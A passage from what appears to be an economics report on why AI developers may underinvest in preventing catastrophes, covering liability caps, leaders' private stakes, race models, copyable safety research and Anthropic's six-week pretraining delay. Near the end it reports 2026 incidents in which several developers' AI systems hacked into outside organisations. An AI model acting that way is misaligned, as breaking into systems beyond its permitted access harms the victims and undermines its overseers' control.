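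Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, are closer to the catastrophic accidents this report is about. The number of blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69 per cent. A national change in technology or prices could have caused some of that, so Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such rule change, and estimated a fall of 51 per cent. This result is less certain than the figures on exits because blowouts are infrequent and the records could not reliably link them to individual firms.

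The Texas rule made firms face costs they could previously escape and gave insurers a reason to screen them, so the study can't show how much the cap alone had reduced care. Plugging an old well is also a predictable expense, unlike a once-in-a-century disaster. But the study is strong evidence that the ability to go bankrupt affects both how firms behave and which firms do the dangerous work.

### Moving the hazard to a firm that cannot pay

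A wealthy firm can escape the cost of an accident by having someone poorer take on the risk. Ringleb and Wiggins looked for signs of this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), a study of hazards, such as workplace carcinogens, whose harm can take decades to appear. They estimated that the desire to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. Trout counts the study, along with Boomhower's, as strong evidence for the judgment-proof effect. Its evidence is less direct than Boomhower's, because the number of small firms in an industry can grow for many other reasons.

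Large companies can get similar protection without selling anything by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary, because a parent company is normally not responsible for its subsidiary's debts. Akey and Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder, in some parts of the country, to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent at the plants of subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, compared with those whose legal position hardly changed. The plants appear to have invested less in equipment that reduces pollution, and they were not producing more.

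The same incentive affects the market for old oil wells. An owner must eventually seal a well to stop it leaking methane or contaminating groundwater. Sealing typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, which can be more than a well near the end of its life will still earn. Such a well can still be worth buying for a firm that expects to go bankrupt before it has to pay for the sealing.

*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. In a typical year, 8 per cent of the wells changed operators, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Low-value wells changed hands most often and tended to go to smaller firms. Five years after a transfer, a well that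 had stopped producing was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that had stayed with its owner. The gap was widest for wells transferred between small firms.

A firm may also sell an old well to a small firm for an innocent reason, because the small firm may have lower costs and be able to keep the well running profitably. NBER reports some support for this, since wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production, though they produced less. But Armitage and colleagues found that transferred wells overall produced about as much as other wells, so more efficient operation doesn't seem to explain all the sales.

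An AI developer can most easily shift a hazard to a smaller firm after training. Training a frontier model takes far more capital than a shell company could raise, but a start-up with few assets can build a risky product on someone else's model. If courts held only the start-up responsible for an accident, the developer could earn fees from a dangerous use while risking little of its own money. How much responsibility a developer could avoid this way depends on liability law.

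### Which AI developers could pay

Drillers with $1 million in annual revenue are a poor guide to companies worth hundreds of billions. Trout asked which AI developers could survive a judgment of $20 billion, an amount he chose because it is about the most insurance any company seems able to buy. Using figures from mid-2025, he found it extremely unlikely that such a judgment would bankrupt Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, each of which had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

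Start-ups looked much weaker. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion and OpenAI's at $300 billion, but most of their assets were algorithms, brands and skilled staff. Creditors would find the algorithms and brands hard to sell, and staff in California can leave for a competitor because the state does not enforce non-compete agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI might have raised the money from investors if the accident hadn't scared them off. Smaller developers such as Mistral, then worth about $6 billion, would probably have failed.

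The finances of the leading start-ups have changed greatly since then. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026. The company went public in November at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion from the public, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and another $26 billion from a private share sale. The new money alone would cover Trout's judgment five times over.

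As of May, OpenAI's most recent valuation was $852 billion, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily. It could raise $20 billion by selling new shares worth about 2 per cent of the company, provided investors still valued it that highly after the accident. xAI, which Trout valued at $80 billion, now belongs to SpaceX. Khomyn puts SpaceX's value at its June listing at $1.77 trillion, though much of that comes from rockets and satellites. For damage of $20 billion, the judgment-proof argument therefore no longer applies to the best-known developers, though it probably still applies to many small ones.

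Trout had already concluded, to his own surprise, that other problems distort developers' incentives more than this one does. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against accidents. He thinks not, because a firm already stands to lose its future profits in a bankruptcy, which the simple model leaves out. That is a good objection when the accident would cause $20 billion in harm, but it has much less force at $5 trillion, because the harm would exceed everything the firm could lose, including all its future profits.

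A higher valuation strengthens a developer's incentive to take care, and can change its decision. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $850 million a week (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Suppose a developer with that revenue finds a 1 in 1,000 chance that its new model will cause a $5 trillion disaster, and that a delay costing one week's revenue would remove the risk. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the delay is clearly worthwhile for society. A developer with $800 billion at stake would release the model immediately, because its expected loss is $800 million, less than the cost of the delay. A developer with $2 trillion at stake would wait, because its expected loss is $2 billion.

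But this protection weakens when the share price falls. On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The founders' stake of about 10 per cent was worth nearly $150 billion at the issue price of $83, which implies a value for the whole company of around $1.5 trillion at that price and $1.75 trillion at the close. The company therefore lost roughly $260 billion in value between the open and the close, or 13 times Trout's judgment. If the AI boom ended, developers could have much less to lose while their models remained just as dangerous.

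### Harm beyond any developer's means

A developer's market value overstates what victims could collect. The disaster that led to the lawsuits would drive away customers and might lead governments to ban the product, so the shares would be worth far less just when the company needed to sell them. Unpaid suppliers could also compete with the victims in a bankruptcy. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power, according to The Korea Times.

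If a company fails when it owes half its market value, as Baker assumes, Anthropic could pay about $1 trillion. Its shareholders can lose at most the roughly $2 trillion their shares are worth. Trout put the market values of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the low trillions in 2025, so their limits are probably of the same order or somewhat higher. Every AI developer therefore becomes judgment-proof somewhere between $1 trillion and a few trillion dollars of harm. Insurers could not make up the difference, because the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers is about $1.1 trillion.

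The damage from an engineered pathogen could exceed that limit without coming close to ending civilisation. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly what American regulators use to value a life saved, 200,000 deaths amount to $2 trillion. A pandemic that killed two million people would do ten times as much harm but cost the developer's shareholders no more.

On Baker's curve, a $2 trillion cap matters little when the harm is $5 trillion, but much more when the harm is $200 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. The firm still spends $27 million and leaves a 1 in 230,000 chance of disaster, but that chance now represents about $870 million of expected harm. Spending another $40 million would cut the expected harm to about $9 million. The firm would not spend it, because it would gain less than $9 million from doing so.

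## Whether danger to the firm's own people and owners is incentive enough

The cap on a firm's losses weakens its incentives because the owners can lose only their shares. But a disaster that kills everyone would also kill a developer's leaders, their families and the shareholders. According to this objection, developers already have the strongest possible reason to prevent extinction and don't need a court or regulator to give them another.

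The objection is right that no one can profit from extinction. A leader who was sure a new model would kill everyone would have no selfish reason to release it, whatever the company stood to earn. But leaders face much less personal danger from a disaster that most people would survive. If a pandemic killed two million of the world's eight billion people, a chief executive at average risk would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of being among them. Even where extinction is possible, a developer is more likely to face a small risk, which it could reduce by spending money or waiting, than a choice between safety and certain death.

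### What the leaders would give up

Suppose a new model carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of human extinction, and the company has 100 leaders who each value their own life at $10 billion. Each leader would then pay $10 million to remove the risk. An ordinary person would pay $10,000, at the customary American value of $10 million a life.

| Who bears the risk | What they stand to lose | Value of removing a 1 in 1,000 risk |
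|---|---|---|
| 100 leaders | $10 billion each | $1 billion |
| Shareholders in a $2 trillion company, counting only their shares | $2 trillion in all | $2 billion |
| 330 million Americans | $10 million each | $3.3 trillion |

The risk to the leaders' own lives costs them, in dollar terms, about 1/3,300 of what the risk costs the American public. These assumptions favour the objection, since they set the value of a leader's life at 1,000 times that of an ordinary one and leave out everyone outside the United States. The gap would close only if each leader valued their own life at $33 trillion, more than a year's American GDP.

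The gap matters most when safety is expensive. At Anthropic's 2026 revenue of about $850 million a week, the leaders and shareholders together would accept a delay of three and a half weeks to remove the risk. They would refuse a delay that cost $10 billion, although the public would gain 330 times that amount. A delay would also deprive customers of a useful product, but their loss would have to be enormous to outweigh the public's gain.

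When precautions are cheap, the leaders' fear for their own lives could be enough to remove most of the risk. On the curve that Baker used for a cyberattack, every $20 million of spending cuts the risk to a tenth. If the same curve applied here, that fear would justify spending about $41 million, which would reduce the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 115,000. Americans would still face an expected loss of $29 billion. Another $70 million would remove nearly all of it, but the leaders would gain too little to justify spending it.

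A catastrophe could kill shareholders as well as wipe out their investment. For someone with $10,000 of the company's stock in a pension fund, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is as bad as losing the entire holding. Such a shareholder might want a long delay but has almost no votes, and managers who try to raise the share price ignore the risk to that shareholder's life.

### What a selfish society would spend

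Even if people would pay $3.3 trillion to remove a risk, spending that much could be unwise, because it might remove very little of the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tries to allow for this. Jones begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

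In Jones's model, people decide what share of their income, x, to spend each year on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The risk that remains is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. In the baseline case the risk is 1 per cent over ten years and money can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. People care about their own lives and place no value on future generations.

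In the model, it is optimal to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. If people care only about themselves, changing one assumption at a time gives optimal spending of between 5.9 per cent, when money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 23.2 per cent, when the initial risk is 2 per cent. Placing a modest value on future generations raises the baseline figure to 29.5 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. It is also zero when the initial risk is 1 in 1,000 and the other baseline assumptions are unchanged.

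These shares look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Ten years at 15.8 per cent comes to nearly 1.6 years of GDP, yet Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The model appears to count the safety gained from a decade of spending but only one year of lost consumption as its cost. If the cost also covers the full decade, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

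The case for spending then depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Jones had no data on this and had to choose a figure. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, Jones's modelling suggests spending at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years that would cost each person about $9,400. At $10 million a life, the spending would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to about 0.906 per cent. That is a small reduction, though nobody knows whether the spending would achieve it.

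Despite the problem with the percentages, Jones is right that people who care nothing for posterity can still have good reason to pay for protection against extinction. Shulman and Thornley argue the same in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, using standard cost-benefit analysis. Jones concludes that the AI companies' choices impose "huge externalities" on everyone else. The companies' leaders weigh the danger to themselves, and the rest of the population has no say in the decision.

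### Leaders who would take the gamble

So far this section has considered only what the leaders could lose. They may also expect AI to make them richer and help them live longer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for such benefits.

Whether danger to a firm's own people and owners is incentive enough depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. With logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, people would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction for very rapid growth. More cautious people would accept a few per cent at most. In slides for a 2025 talk, Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs might be among the less cautious.

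Even cautious people would accept more risk from AI if it could lengthen their lives. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that halving mortality could raise the acceptable risk from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more. A rich person gains little from another million dollars but still values another decade of life. Someone who cares only about expected years of life would accept any risk of immediate death below 50 per cent in exchange for double the life expectancy.

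If everyone shared these benefits, the public might want to accept the risk too. The market fails when leaders expect a larger share of the gains than other people, or mind the danger less. Suppose a leader values their life at $10 billion and expects a release to bring them wealth and fame worth $100 million. That leader would accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction, even if the model did little for anyone else.

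The gamble looks worse if the developer can wait. *The AI Dilemma* compares using a dangerous technology with giving up its benefits, but a developer may be able to make the technology safer first. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Jones's model to allow for economic growth without advanced AI and for a pause to work on safety. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. A leader may still prefer to go ahead if they expect to die before a long pause ends or believe that a rival will build the technology anyway.

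### When the most optimistic developer decides

Disagreement about the risk creates a problem even if every leader is unselfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects them all, and each acts if they judge it beneficial. A harmful action then goes ahead if just one of them mistakenly judges it beneficial.

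Let V be the true value of the action, which is negative, and let each of N people estimate it with an independent random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of those errors, the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single decision-maker wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent with four decision-makers and 82 per cent with ten. This can happen even if none of them is biased or greedy and all of them care deeply about survival.

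The same logic produces the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth. Experienced bidders lower their bids to allow for this. Bostrom and colleagues show that people who can act alone should likewise demand a better case before acting. In one version of their model, the estimated benefit should exceed 0.54 when two people could act and 1 when four could, rather than just zero. A developer that followed this advice would treat its rivals' reluctance to release a similar model as evidence that its own estimate was too optimistic.

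The calculation probably overstates the effect of adding AI developers, because their errors are correlated. They read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and run similar tests. A single outlier is therefore less likely to act, but the developers are more likely to all make the same mistake.

Another objection is that people who act without permission often turn out to be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues this and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their rule. That is a good reason not to give every developer a veto over every release. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because we can only look back on risks that humanity survived.

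Overconfidence makes the errors worse by pushing them all toward underestimating the risk. Trout expects it to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups, and also points to availability bias, the tendency to underrate dangers when examples don't come easily to mind. Founders in particular may be overconfident, because people who doubt that they can build a technology safely are less likely to start a company to build it. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 but the leaders in the illustration believe it is 1 in 10,000, they will give up only $100 million, rather than $1 billion, to remove it.

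This is an inference from what is known about start-ups in general, not a measurement of AI founders' beliefs. Jones names three of those founders, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, among the experts who have warned that AI could be catastrophic. They may be realistic about the technology and still overrate their ability to control it. Their decision to keep building shows at least that fear of a shared catastrophe does not stop development.

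### Why investors do not correct the mistake

Financial markets can penalize a company for underestimating ordinary dangers. An investor who thinks a dam collapse is more likely than a mining company believes can short its shares by borrowing them, selling them and buying them back more cheaply after the accident. This selling lowers the share price before any accident, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. But an investor who expects a company to cause human extinction can't profit from shorting it, because the investor would die too.

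In asset-pricing theory, the price today of an asset that pays Y at a future date is E[MY]. Here M is the value investors place on receiving a dollar in a given future, and E is the average over all possible futures. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that M is zero after extinction because no one remains to spend the money. They show that the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on futures in which investors survive.

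The result also applies to AI companies. Suppose a careless developer creates a 1 per cent risk of extinction and a careful rival creates none. Both companies' shares become worthless if the careless one destroys the world, so the danger lowers both prices by the same proportion. Investors can't protect themselves by selling the careless company's shares and buying the careful one's. If skipping safety work makes the careless company more profitable in the futures where everyone survives, its shares will be worth more than its rival's.

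Short sellers could still make money before any catastrophe if other investors became frightened, or if a smaller accident led a government to close the company. Their trades would then reflect the chance of a scare. They could not profit this way from a danger that gave no warning.

### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, agree that extinction risk cannot show up as a gap between the prices of stocks and bonds, since extinction would make both worthless. But they argue that it should show up in the general level of interest rates. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so if many people expect this, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to pay higher interest.

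A standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between the present and the future, and ρ is the extra weight they give to the present. A risk of extinction raises ρ by roughly the annual probability of dying. Very rapid growth also raises the rate, because people who expect to be rich need to save less. In an example by Chow and colleagues, the rate is 2 per cent when growth is 1 per cent, and 31 per cent when AI raises growth to 30 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the argument about growth, but the argument about extinction does not depend on that one.

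There is good evidence that people save less when they expect shorter lives. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where people saved more after AIDS treatment became available and lengthened their life expectancy. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) found that Americans who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for other differences between them. These studies support the mechanism, but they do not show how much a shared fear would move interest rates.

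Interest rates show little sign of widespread fear so far. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. That rate is hard to reconcile with a market that expects extinction or 30 per cent growth within a decade or two.

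It is easier to reconcile with investors seeing a serious but modest risk. By the formula, a 10 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years would add only about 0.35 percentage points to the rate. A 1 in 1,000 chance over the same period would add about 0.003 points, too little to distinguish from the effects of inflation, government borrowing and the cost of building data centres. We might therefore be able to infer from interest rates that investors expect the end of the world soon, but not whether they have noticed a risk large enough to justify a long delay.

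Changes in bond yields around particular events might reveal more than their general level. Andrews and Farboodi studied American government bonds around 30 dates when leading developers released models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected advanced AI sooner. Growing fear of extinction should have pushed yields up instead. A follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields did rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

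Investors may have become less worried about extinction or expected slower growth in consumption. Andrews and Farboodi also consider whether AI shifts wealth to rich households that save more, or improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. They could not determine which explanation is right, but they found that ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in the fear of extinction cannot be the whole explanation.

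Survivable disasters make the signal from interest rates even harder to interpret. If investors expect a catastrophe that leaves them alive but poorer, safe bonds become more attractive and their yields fall. Fear of an engineered pandemic could therefore lower interest rates, while fear of extinction could raise them.

Even a clear signal would give a careless developer little incentive to be more careful. If fear of extinction raised real interest rates by a percentage point, the developer would pay more to borrow, but so would its careful rival and every other borrower. The careless developer could lower everyone's rate by making its model safer, but it would receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

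## Competition, races and safety research that rivals can copy

A developer's rivals affect how much it spends on safety. If it fears coming second, it may skip precautions to save time. If it pays for safety research, its rivals can use the results for free. And if one developer causes an accident, the public may blame all of them. These effects are distinct, though discussions of an "AI race" often treat them as one. Even a developer in no hurry would have too little reason to pay for research that everyone else can copy.

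### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a contest to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

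A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 59.5 per cent and its payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, so they undercut each other until both reach 0.5. They stop there, at a Nash equilibrium, because a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. Each team still has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but the risk of disaster has risen from zero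 to 50 per cent.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas in the paper give for several cases.

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
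| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk always falls when teams feel less enmity or when µ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, is higher. Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

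Better information makes things worse because teams can see when the race is close. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5. At e = 1 the leader chooses safety of 0.3, and the follower could draw level only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain if it won. The leader's choice leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the gap were only 0.05, the chance would be 95 per cent. With the original gap and e = 0.5, the leader could choose safety of 0.6, because the follower would gain something from the leader's success and would take fewer risks to prevent it.

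These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Real races may have more than one winner, and a precaution may reduce speed by more or less than it adds in safety. But racing can reduce safety even without insolvency or harm to strangers. The teams in the model suffer the disaster themselves, and they would choose complete safety if they were not racing. A developer's fear for its own survival therefore protects less when it also fears losing the race.

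### Why most industries do not race to the bottom

Many industries reward the first firm to market without becoming steadily more dangerous. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, considered why firms in such industries, such as drug companies, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, industry self-regulation, liability and customers already make established firms bear much of the cost of their failures, so firms still compete but keep safety above a minimum level.

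They expected the floor to be lower in AI, partly because buyers cannot easily judge the risks and outsiders would bear much of the harm. Companies can also move to another country if one government regulates them strictly.

Even so, Askell and colleagues did not assume that firms would race. The second firm into a market can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the law to settle. A race might also never end, with firms always trying to stay a little ahead. A firm that falls behind in such a race can catch up later, and rivals that compete repeatedly can reward each other's caution.

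Until recently, AI looked like this kind of race, with several developers selling similar models and regularly overtaking one another, but that may be changing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a small lead can grow this way, coming first is worth more. Askell and colleagues warned that a sudden leap could turn the repeated game into something closer to a single round, in which firms have less reason to cooperate.

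A newer model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, allows the harm from losing control of AI to exceed the value of winning. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes four outcomes: both competitors pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. A belief that the winner takes everything leaves the least room for agreement.

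In both models, a race is dangerous mainly when the competitors think a rival's victory would be terrible for them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering the stakes through joint projects, shared discoveries or mergers.

### When competition makes AI safer

The race model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but some safety research also improves the product, as training on human feedback did. Suppose one unit of safety costs a team only k units of score. The equilibrium without information becomes

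s = µ/(ken).

If k is one half, two competing teams choose complete safety instead of a safety level of 0.5, and five competing teams choose 0.4 instead of 0.2. Even bitter rivals will adopt a precaution that doesn't slow them down.

But developers can choose each precaution separately, and competition favours alignment windfalls, which have a low k, over costlier precautions such as a month of extra testing. The average cost of safety work could therefore be low while developers skip the precautions that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

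Customers can also reward the safer firm when they can see the difference, and employees may be better placed than most customers to see it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies compete for staff partly on how responsibly they behave. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

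That is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, but it fits what Delaney and colleagues suggested about interpretability research, which seems to attract talented recruits even though customers rarely see it. The strategy works best for practices that applicants have heard of. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that applicants who want to please Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

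thezvi's larger objection is that Anthropic speeds up its rivals' development as well as improving their safety. Amodei concedes part of this. A company has more influence over others' practices when it leads, but staying in the lead accelerates the whole field. Whether the bargain is a good one depends on whether the practices that spread are good enough for the more capable models that arrive sooner, and thezvi thinks they are "still woefully inadequate".

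### Research that rivals can copy

Safety research is partly a public good. Once a developer publishes a method for detecting deception in a model, every other developer can use it, and one developer's use doesn't leave less for the rest. Trout expects developers to do too little of this research because it has large upfront costs and considerable spillovers, or benefits to firms that did not pay for it.

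Suppose a method would cost $100 million to develop, save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses and save the public $1 billion. The total benefit is $1.2 billion, 12 times the cost. No developer would fund the work alone, because it would spend $100 million to save $40 million. If all five shared the cost, each would pay $20 million and come out $20 million ahead.

Developers that share the cost still don't count the public's benefit. If the method cost $500 million, the five developers would turn it down because together they would save only $200 million, even though society would gain $700 million. Joint research can therefore correct the underinvestment that spillovers cause, but not the externality described earlier.

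Inventors usually deal with copying through patents, which let them charge for an idea, or trade secrets, which keep it from competitors. Either would give a developer more reason to do safety research, but would leave some rivals' models without the resulting safety measures. Askell and colleagues prefer collaboration on shared research problems.

Companies give some of this research away. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, and Amodei presents publication as part of Anthropic's strategy, because other companies can adopt the methods. Publishing can also benefit a company if it attracts recruits, or if a rival's accident would hurt the company too. The papers are good evidence that companies do some safety research despite spillovers, but they don't show how much more the companies would have done if they had captured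 the full benefit.

A developer in a close race has a reason to ignore a published technique for monitoring AI agents, even a free one, if it slows every task. Funding safety research and slowing the race therefore address different problems, and neither can substitute for the other.

### When one firm's accident hurts the others

A serious accident can drive customers away from a whole industry and bring strict new rules for every firm. Trout calls this possibility an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant, which led the country's plant operators to set up their own inspection body.

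Suppose an accident at one of five developers would cost that developer $50 billion and each of the others $30 billion. A 1 per cent chance of that accident has an expected cost of $300 million for each of the other four, or $1.2 billion in total. As a group, those four would gain by paying $500 million for inspections that removed the risk, but none would gain by paying the full $500 million alone, and each would prefer that the others paid. A law that made developers jointly liable for one another's accidents would give each developer more to lose, but it would not by itself determine who pays for the inspections.

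An accident caused by one company's carelessness can also benefit its rivals, because customers who blame only that company may switch to them. So rivals have a reason to police each other only if they would lose more from reduced trust in the industry than they would gain from new customers.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a series of incidents in 2026 that give some evidence on this. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Nine days later, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar intrusion in August. In September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies the previous May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

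Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A shared reputation should encourage responses like Anthropic's review. But Google's delay shows the temptation to keep an incident quiet because news of it would be damaging.

The financial penalty seems to have been small. Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record in November, less than four months after admitting its own intrusions. Investors may have been right not to worry much, since nobody had been hurt in the Hugging Face incident and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal. But a small penalty also means that the fear of a shared scandal may remain weak until an accident is large enough to cause one.

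Firms that police each other can also protect themselves from newcomers. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that rules to slow AI development would burden start-ups and entrench large companies such as Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and The New Indian Express reports that his plan includes an antitrust exemption. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree on minimum safety work and still compete on everything else. An agreement on how fast to improve models is harder to defend this way, because that speed is much of what the companies compete on.

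### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. He said that Anthropic would use the delay mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment work, and that no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

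Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

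The two judgments are about different things. A six-week delay can erase a large part of a company's lead, but Anthropic did not stop its other research during the delay. If its researchers keep finding better methods, the model that starts training in January can be better than the one that would have started in November, and Anthropic recovers much of the lost time. The forecast also covers only how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. It does not measure whether Anthropic's next model will be safer or harder to steal, which was the stated purpose of the delay.

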